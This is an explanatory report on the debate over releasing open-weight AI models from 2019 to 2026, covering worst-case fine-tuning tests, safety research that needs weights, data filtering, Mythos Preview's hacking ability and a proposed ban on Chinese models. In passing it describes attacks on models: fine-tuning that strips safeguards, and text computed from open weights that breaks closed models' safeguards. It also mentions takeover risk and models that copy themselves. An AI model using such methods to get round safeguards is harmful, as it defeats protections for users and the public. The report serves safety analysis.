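By November 2019 OpenAI had concluded that people could fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse (Synced, 2019), but it had already begun releasing the model. In 2025 OpenAI did the dangerous fine-tuning itself before it published any gpt-oss weights. That order is better because nobody can undo a release.

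But OpenAI gave up the chance to learn from a gradual release. In August 2019, it expected staged release, combined with sharing models with partners, to become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI", yet it published both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day. Watching for misuse during a staged release would have revealed little about biological attacks, because they are so rare, but it might have revealed something about fraud or hacking. OpenAI did offer $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems after the release. Their findings could improve later models and tests, but OpenAI could not withdraw the gpt-oss weights.

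In 2019 OpenAI mostly asked whether a larger GPT-2 was much more convincing than the version it had already published, so the company controlled when its baseline changed. In 2025, however, releases from three Chinese companies largely determined how much risk gpt-oss appeared to add.

### Evidence, better tests or a changed market?

Altman promised an open model in March 2025, months before the tests were complete. The test results may explain why OpenAI was willing to release gpt-oss, but they cannot explain why it already wanted to release an open model.

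OpenAI had not found that its earlier caution was mistaken either. GPT-2's good record was weak evidence that a far more capable model would be safe to release, since OpenAI itself had written in 2019 that more reliable and coherent text generators would be more likely to be misused.

Market competition best explains OpenAI's change. Altman's remark about the wrong side of history came less than two weeks after DeepSeek published R1, and OpenAI's public case for gpt-oss was partly about American technology. Altman had proposed an open model in 2022 to discourage competitors, long before OpenAI had a worst-case test for one. Once Chinese models were available, OpenAI had more to lose by not releasing an open model and could argue more convincingly that a release would add little danger.

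The tests still mattered, because without them OpenAI's only argument would have been that others had already released similar models. A High result would at least have made the release hard to defend. The July delay is only weak evidence that OpenAI took that possibility seriously, because the company never said which finding, if any, had prompted the delay.

OpenAI also changed its mind less than Altman's remark suggested, because it kept its strongest models closed. It had decided that it could safely publish a model somewhat weaker than its best, which is compatible with Sutskever's 2016 argument for becoming less open as AI grew more powerful. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, was glad that OpenAI had stopped at 120 billion parameters, because he expected a smaller model to carry less risk of misuse.

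### Thinking Machines and Inkling

In July 2026 Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used worst-case fine-tuning before releasing Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that can process text, images and sound. The company published Inkling's weights on 15 July but held back those of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released Inkling-Small's weights on 30 July.

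A day later, Thinking Machines explained both decisions in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which credits OpenAI for the framework behind its fine-tuning tests. The company had also run its own safety tests and given four outside organisations early access to the model, Inkling. FAR.AI tested whether it would help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, which OpenAI's worst-case tests had not covered. Scale AI and Handshake AI looked at general misuse and at conversations with vulnerable users. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

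Thinking Machines asked something close to OpenAI's second question. It reasoned that its models were not the most capable available, so it mainly needed to know what they added to other open models. OpenAI had also checked gpt-oss against a fixed danger threshold. A developer that considers only what its model adds has no such limit, and by July 2026 the open models available for comparison were much stronger than those of the previous summer. Thinking Machines had even used data generated by one of them, Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling.

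Thinking Machines recognised a gap in the comparison. It wrote that showing a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. A model could do this by accepting photographs, being easy to customise or running on cheaper hardware.

Inkling-Small, for example, matches or beats Inkling on many general tests, but its compressed version needs about 180 gigabytes of memory rather than Inkling's 600, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). If Inkling had been the only open model of its quality, releasing the smaller one would have given many more people access to the same abilities without advancing the frontier. But DeepSeek had already published a model of about Inkling-Small's size and overall quality, so the effect was probably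 small.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives outsiders less to check than they had with gpt-oss. It includes scores for how the model handles harmful requests, but it covers the model's abilities in biology and hacking in only a few sentences, without scores.

Thinking Machines acknowledged that it had described a general approach rather than a complete standard for releases. It recommended widening access in stages, from monitored use on a developer's servers to customisation there and finally to open weights, although it had published Inkling's weights on launch day. It had not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or halt the process, so nobody outside the company could know what result would have kept Inkling's weights private. It promised to publish stop conditions later.

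## 2021–2026: Access to weights for safety research

OpenAI and Thinking Machines could run worst-case fine-tuning because they had their own models' weights. Outsiders who want to run such tests or study a model's internals also need the weights or some substitute for them. For this reason, some people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe have supported publishing weights.

### EleutherAI's argument in 2021

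In *Why Release a Large Language Model*, EleutherAI explained why it was building an open model like GPT-3. It argued that some important safety research, especially interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations), required large trained models because some abilities became noticeable only in them. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". It wanted researchers to study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

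EleutherAI also thought withholding such models was futile. In its view, OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that the method was simple and mainly required money. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them. Connor Leahy said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* that the trend "will not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". Releasing a model would, however, give academics access they could not otherwise afford.

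The percentages were guesses, and the argument works only if the most dangerous people can afford to train a model. That may be true of governments that spread disinformation, but a novice who wants to make a virus could never train a large model and could easily download one.

EleutherAI's support for releasing weights had a limit. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as GPT-3. Nobody could know what such a model might do. Size turned out to be a poor measure of danger, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has fewer parameters than GPT-3 but is far more capable.

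EleutherAI's Stella Biderman said in a statement to the US Senate that the group had released three models in two years that were each the world's largest open-source language model at the time. OpenAI came to accept part of the argument for open weights, listing "academic research on the internals of AI models" among their benefits in its comment to NTIA.

### Which research needs weights

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, studied what outsiders can learn with different kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "black-box" access, in which an auditor can only send requests and read the answers, from "white-box" access to the weights and internal computations. It also considers access to information about how the developer trained the model. The table extends this classification to retraining and replication.

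| Research | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Asking questions, or trying prompts that might get round safeguards | Ordinary access to the model |
| Using the model's internal numbers to calculate which prompts will break its safeguards | Weights |
| Studying the model's internal computations | Weights |
| Fine-tuning the model to reveal hidden abilities | Weights, or a service that allows fine-tuning |
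| Tracing a bias to its source | Training data and details of the training |
| Training the model again on different data | Data, code and a lot of computing power |
| Repeating an experiment exactly | The same version of the model |

The main weakness of black-box tests is that they can reveal a flaw but cannot show that there isn't one. An auditor who suspects that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics can try thousands of conversations and find nothing, but the next one might reveal the flattery. With the weights, the auditor can check whether the model's internal numbers encode a user's politics at all. If they don't, that is much stronger evidence that the model won't flatter people in this way.

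Open weights can also help researchers test closed models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used an open model's weights to calculate text that broke its safeguards, then tried the same text on the closed models. Criminals can use this method too.

In the mathbabe post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), an algorithm auditor replied that the paper was what happens when academics write about work done mostly outside academia. Black-box access probably is fine for many audits, such as finding out whether a bank's software rejects more women than men. But black-box access is much less reliable for finding an ability that a model shows only after fine-tuning.

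### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned the dangerous material, and fine-tuning the weights for a few hundred steps can usually undo them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tried to prevent a model from learning the material in the first place.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, a program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged about 8% of those in the main phase. For one model, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. For another, they used a small AI model to check the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored those that seemed harmless. This check took less than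 1% as much computing power as the training.

The researchers then tested the models with fairly harmless questions used as a proxy test for knowledge about biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

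Next, the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden topics. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

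Filtering failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, because the model could read the answer there. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, since a novice might find the right paper but not understand it unaided.

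The attack was also cheap. It took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost $136 at $4 an hour each. The researchers think good training data would be a bigger obstacle, because the dataset they used and its accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. But only one attacker has to pay for the data, after which anyone can download the modified model.

It is also unclear how well the method works on leading models. The experimental models were weak for their size, could not hold a conversation and handled only text. OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss seems to have achieved little. The February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* says there is "no evidence" that new training methods will withstand fine-tuning. That was too strong, because *Deep Ignorance* had provided some evidence six months earlier,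 although only for one kind of knowledge in small models.

### What else the open models revealed

O'Brien's team also retested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text filtered out. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. If so, filtering might let developers release a model that knows little about viruses, but not one that reliably refuses to write a threatening letter.

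Another experiment built on research at Anthropic, whose staff had changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. O'Brien's team used Claude to rewrite the biology papers with errors in them and added the results to the training data. This did not work much better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The failure suggests that the technique is hard to use on a large scale. It does not refute Anthropic's result, because the team blamed its own documents and simple tests.

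Outsiders can't investigate developers' claims about filtering in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its models and code so that others could test its claims, but withheld the filtered dataset as a precaution.

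### Casper's view and the list of open problems

By November 2025, Casper was focusing on how to make open-weight models safer. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable*, Casper (2025) said it was hard to overstate how beneficial these models were for spreading power and enabling safety research. He also discussed the damage, estimating that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models that people had modified to remove safeguards.

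In the talk itself, Casper observed that a powerful new open-weight model was appearing every few weeks, but he did not argue for the word "inevitable". The prediction is separate from his claim about benefits. Someone who thinks every release is a mistake could still work on lasting safeguards if releases are going to happen anyway. His 2024 paper had recommended giving auditors more access while keeping weights on developers' computers, and warned that leaks could enable misuse. The talk does not show that he had changed his mind.

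In March 2026 Casper and his co-authors published *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which lists 16 problems in five areas. They also checked what the developers of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 had reported.

| Area | Example of an unsolved problem | Models whose documents mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Filtering knowledge that helps both hackers and defenders | 6 of 10 |
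| Training that resists tampering | Making safeguards survive more than a few hundred steps of fine-tuning | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of tampering | Finding the worst modification without trying them all | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | Keeping part of a model on the developer's servers without letting users reconstruct it | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing models | Marking weights so that the mark survives later changes | 0 of 10 |

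A developer may do more than it reports, so these figures are better evidence of poor documentation than of missing safeguards. But some of the techniques barely exist yet. One proposal would encrypt a model so that people can use it only with the developer's help, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a leading model has.

The co-authors included Elizabeth Seger and Yoshua Bengio, who had both argued in 2023 against publishing the most dangerous models, and Rishi Bommasani, who had questioned the evidence for restrictions. They agreed that a good future would involve "a balance of proprietary and open-weight model development". They left open which models developers should publish, so this agreement does not show that any of them had changed sides. They wrote that some models might be too dangerous to release even with safeguards, while keeping others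 closed might concentrate too much power. They also conceded that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only make this difficult.

### Why some people who fear AI takeover don't oppose open weights

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was unusually explicit in weighing the research benefits of publishing weights against the deaths it could cause. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), he considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing their weights would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He still thought publication would probably do more good than harm, because safety research and greater public awareness would reduce the risk of AI taking over.

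Greenblatt thought AI takeover and other sources might kill about 20% of humanity in expectation, or roughly 1.6 billion people. On his figures, a year of open releases would therefore have to reduce that toll by only

100,000 ÷ 1,600,000,000 = 1/16,000

to save as many lives as it cost. Someone who put the expected toll at 0.02% of humanity would need a reduction of one-sixteenth. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his fear of takeover. It also depends on the value of the extra research, which he did not try to calculate.

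Greenblatt called such releases "a large tax in blood" and refused to campaign for them, but he thought it would be a mistake for people worried about takeover to campaign against them. His position depended on what models could do. He expected open weights to become harmful once models could substantially speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves independently, though he did not say that he had ever been more opposed to release. Whatever companies decided about release, he wanted them to filter out virology data and support better screening of DNA orders.

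Scott Alexander, a commentator rather than an alignment researcher, objected to OpenAI's plans for openness in 2015 but declared himself neutral in August 2026, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He explained that he had once expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone compete with the leading developers. Training turned out to require enormous computing power, and he now thinks people who download a model "can use it but not improve upon it". That view ignores fine-tuning, though few of them could train a better model from scratch.

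Alexander's other reasons are mostly tactical. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give people some warning, and he thinks a campaign for a ban would fail and use up political capital. He would rather wait for a small disaster to persuade governments to act. A ban passed at that point could not recall the models already released, and Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare that a large attack might become possible before any small one happens.

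Greenblatt thinks some dangerous releases would do more good than harm, while Alexander mainly thinks opposing releases now is a bad use of effort. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, told Canadian parliamentarians that models that might help someone make an unprecedented bioweapon should probably not spread freely. But he wanted developers to "open source all the ones we can that don't impose those risks", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Neither he, Greenblatt nor Alexander defended open weights as a right.

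### Would smaller models be enough?

One reader of Greenblatt's post replied that safety researchers had hardly used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and had mostly worked with an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 and a 32-billion-parameter model called QwQ. If so, developers could publish small models for research and withhold the largest. Others answered that researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters, and would use larger ones as the tools improved.

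The reader was largely right about developing methods. O'Brien's team learned a lot from models with 6.9 billion parameters. The team needed open data and a great deal of donated computing power, but did not need any company to publish a leading model. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying the internal computations of its open Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Producing the tools required storing about 110 petabytes of data, so for many researchers the cost of studying a model may be a bigger obstacle than access to its weights.

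Small models are much less useful for testing whether a method still works on the most capable models, or for studying abilities that only those models have. Old models have the same problem, though researchers can keep using weights that are already public. Small models also may not stay safe to publish, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same number of parameters.

### Could researchers have access without a public release?

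Casper and colleagues described several ways to give auditors deep access while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Auditors could send their own programs to run on the model and receive only the results, or develop tests on a mock version for the developer to run on the real one. They could also work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues suggested that the risk of a leak need not be greater than the risk from the developer's own employees.

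Such access could support most of the research in the first table, including interpretability and fine-tuning, without giving the model to criminals. Greenblatt accepted that better access for safety researchers would make the benefits of open weights "substantially lower". But providing this access would not be easy, because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. A company might therefore have good reason to refuse a request, and someone would have to settle the dispute.

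Keeping outside researchers independent of AI companies is the harder problem. OpenAI, for example, set the terms of METR's review of gpt-oss. AI companies can choose who examines their models, whereas nuclear inspectors have rights under international agreements. Vetted access would be a much better substitute for open weights if a regulator or another neutral body decided who got it and researchers could publish unwelcome findings.

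Even properly independent vetted access would exclude many students and researchers who have no reputation yet, and nobody could repeat an experiment after the company retired the model. Public weights avoid both problems, although *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that some open-weight developers also put legal or technical obstacles in the way of safety testing. Avoiding these problems is a good reason to publish a model that adds little danger. But if a model could help a novice cause a pandemic, independent vetted access would provide most of the research benefit at much less risk, so the case for public release would have to rest mainly on something other than safety research.

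## April–July 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 and the fight over a ban

In April 2026 Anthropic gave vetted outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking and that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. It chose people who defend software rather than safety researchers. Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a strong model whose weights it planned to publish, and officials in Washington began arguing about whether to ban Chinese models.

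### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and wrote many of the programs needed to exploit them.

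Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need stronger safeguards than the company or, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. These are hard to build because attackers and defenders ask a model many of the same questions.

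Restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from attackers only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. The capability lag between closed and open-weight models therefore became the most important number in the dispute. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare.

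Suppose a closed model finds 1,000 flaws, and people fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after four months, attackers can still use 250 of them. If it arrives after seven months, they can use about 88. But if fixing half of the remaining flaws takes a year, as it might with hospital equipment, attackers can still use about 794 after four months and 667 after seven, so the three extra months reduce the number by a much smaller proportion.

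### How far behind the open models were

AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's performance on hacking and other subjects. The research group Epoch AI compared many models on a general index that combines results from different tests.

| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
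|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects combined | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | The best open models since January 2026 | Varies | 4 months on average |

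AISI's short tasks ranged from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience. In the long test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack required 32 steps in the right order and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the long test weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models, so they were catching up.

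The estimates differ mainly because open models were closer to the frontier in some subjects than in others. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test kept private so that developers could not train on the questions.

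The estimates also carry a lot of statistical uncertainty. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from the previous August, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. An average over several models is more reliable, but it still depends on the subject. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used the newer GLM-5.3 to estimate a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking.

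These figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level open models are at now, so they could not establish when an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear. Mythos Preview was also an unusually large jump. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an equivalent would arrive between early August and early November 2026, but AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

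### Lambert's case against new restrictions

Nathan Lambert, the researcher behind the ATOM Project, responded to the alarm in Interconnects within days of the Mythos announcement. He argued that critics were using one specific danger to oppose open models in general, and that they wrongly assumed open models would stay a constant time behind closed ones. He expected the best open models to fall further behind in overall ability. He called a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" because it let people study a new ability in closed models before everyone had it.

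He also argued that having a model's weights is not enough to make someone a capable hacker. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters, so running it would take about 100 high-end chips and cost around $10,000 a day. An attacker would also need good software tools for the model to use. He concluded that such a model would make the best attackers more capable but would not enable every teenager to carry out attacks.

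This answers fears about amateurs well, but not fears about organised criminals. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that, according to the US Justice Department, the hacking group Scattered Spider took part in more than 100 intrusions that brought in over $100 million in ransoms. That is roughly $1 million per intrusion, enough to run Lambert's imagined model for 100 days. Costs may also fall. On AISI's long test, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the price.

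Lambert found the danger to computer networks much more tangible than earlier fears about biology, and he acknowledged that releasing a model with strong enough hacking skills might be "morally grey". He wanted people to measure how far open models lagged in hacking specifically and to check independently whether Project Glasswing was working. If open models were keeping up and the defensive work was weak, he was willing to consider regulating particular abilities. Evidence could therefore change his position, but no hacking test would address his view that the world should not depend on one private company for the security of its infrastructure.

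### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters and cost much less to use than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Uren notes that it came third among all models in one independent ranking, second in another, and first in a test of website design. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

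On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi's success had revived a push for a ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have effectively cut off unlicensed American access. Officials had also discussed a security warning, supply-chain rules, and an order making American companies liable for breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Colleagues who did not want to stifle innovation had stopped all four proposals, but some of those colleagues had since left.

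A month earlier, a panel from several US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

In the week after Kimi K3's launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through large-scale, covert distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation and open development, so he was objecting to theft rather than to the release of weights.

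On 23 July UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. It was the strongest open-weight model yet at hacking, but it did not match Claude Mythos Preview. In the simulated company network it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. On ExploitBench it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone had given it access.

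A ban on American use of such a model would have done little to prevent misuse, because foreign hackers could still download the model. It might have protected American companies from hidden flaws in Chinese models, and it would have deprived Chinese developers of customers. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* observed that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open-weight models in general. But most of the best ones were Chinese, so American supporters of open weights had good reason to worry.

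Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended open models on 24 July in his first post on X. He shared *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft also published, which had 25 initial signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and more than 270 when Microsoft closed the list. Anthropic did not sign. After several days of criticism, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July.

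### The letter and the reply, claim by claim

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* combines factual claims, forecasts and values.

| Claim in the letter | Kind | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations can build on open models without training their own or always paying top prices | Fact | True, and Amodei agrees |
| Developers cannot control published weights, and modified versions are hard to trace | Fact | True, and Amodei agrees |
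| Closed models can fail or suffer misuse in ways outsiders cannot detect | Fact | True, though outsiders can't see who misuses an open model either |
| Competition from open models will spread the gains of AI widely | Forecast | Likely for prices, less certain for the power of chip and cloud companies |
| Premature restrictions will drive innovation overseas | Forecast | Depends on the restriction and on what other countries do |
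| Open models will help defenders find and fix flaws | Forecast | Well supported, but attackers will benefit too |
| Customers should control the AI they depend on | Value | Evidence can show how much control they gain, but not what it is worth |
| America should lead by spreading AI through its economy, not just by having the best model | Value | Depends on what one wants leadership for |

Amodei agreed with much of this. His reply, published by Anthropic, makes different forecasts and gives priority to a different danger.

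| Claim in the reply | Kind | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals or hostile states | Forecast | Very likely, since they could still download the weights |
| China cannot build stronger models than America without American chips | Forecast | Plausible for now, but depends on China's own chip production |
| Distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones | Fact | Disputed as an explanation of Kimi K3 |
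| Biology may strongly favour attackers | Forecast | Plausible, and very hard to test safely |
| Models without dangerous capabilities are a public good | Value | Few people would object, but they may disagree about which models qualify |
| An authoritarian government with the strongest AI is the most serious danger | Forecast and value | People can accept the danger and still rank misuse or corporate power above it |
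| Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests | Value | Depends on who should bear the burden of proof |

Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, a company whose models others might copy, wrote that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance, and Lambert also thought people overstated distillation's importance, according to Uren. If they are right, blocking distillation will lengthen the lag less than Amodei hopes.

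The letter's signatories and Amodei also disagreed about when the government should act. The signatories wanted protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wanted models tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release, with less capable models exempt. He wrote that this testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk. Waiting for demonstrated harm is riskier with open models than with closed ones, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published.

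Mandatory tests could still keep some open models off the market because, for now, the same rule is harder for open models to meet than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model with dangerous abilities might pass by showing that its safeguards work, but anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Its developer would probably have to show that the model lacked the abilities, or find safeguards that last. Amodei mentioned new training methods that might help.

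### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Amodei rejected the idea that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". The signatories had made the weaker claims that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that open models improve defence. Both could be true even if attackers gained more. But the signatories used these claims to argue against restricting open weights, and that argument is much weaker if attackers do gain more.

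The security researcher Joshua Saxe had set out the full argument three weeks earlier in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). He points out that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before anyone else sees it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds little for them, while defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt it. He adds that criminals have had AI for writing deceptive messages for several years, but it has not transformed their operations.

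Some evidence for this appeared in July. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate its intruder after closed models refused. The Linux kernel's developers disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, and Uren thought AI tools had probably found them. But a flaw stops being useful to attackers only when people install the fix. The companies with the most computing power also tend to be good at installing fixes, while a small hospital may leave the same machine running for years.

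Part of Saxe's argument supports wide access to closed models better than it supports open weights. He thinks attackers will avoid relying on closed models because developers monitor users and block abuse. If so, a developer could sell a closed model to many defenders while giving attackers comparatively little help, and would lose that advantage by publishing the weights. Saxe concedes that stronger American open-weight models would help attackers work unobserved. He still supports releasing them, mainly because he thinks it is more dangerous for much of the democratic world's software to depend on models that China indirectly controls.

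Amodei's counterexample was biological weapons. He thought defence against a weaponised virus would take years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. The letter does not mention biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast, so Saxe could be right about hacking and Amodei about pandemics.

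Amodei wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question, but testing can answer only part of it. A test may show that a model can exploit a flaw, but not how soon hospitals will install the fix. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders. To compare the two sides, researchers need to know how quickly people repair real systems and how often attackers succeed. GLM-5.3 would provide some of that evidence in the autumn.

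### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

Several of the first 25 signatories had defended open models in 2023, including Mozilla, Meta, Hugging Face, IBM, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz. The newcomers were larger and had closer ties to government. Nvidia, Microsoft and the defence contractor Palantir signed at the start, and Google, Amazon and OpenAI joined later. Four of the first 25 (Nvidia, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation) supported open weights even though they had access to Mythos Preview as partners in Project Glasswing.

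Mozilla's 2023 statement had brought companies together with a lawyer from EFF and critics of big technology firms, who signed as individuals. Organisations signed the 2026 letter, and the first 25 included no university or civil-liberties group. The signatories still wanted to avoid concentrating AI in a few hands, but they now linked this to American leadership, even though one of them, Mistral, is French. The letter did not oblige anyone to publish weights, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their best models closed.

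Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and would benefit from having customers besides a few large developers that are designing their own chips. Replit, which sells programming tools based on other companies' models, wanted Chinese competition to push prices down. Emily Forlini describes these interests in Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), and suspects that OpenAI was mainly worried about the government deciding which models companies could offer.

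Anthropic would have gained from a ban, as Amodei admitted. The company was worth $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei explicitly opposed a ban, which counts against that accusation, though tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

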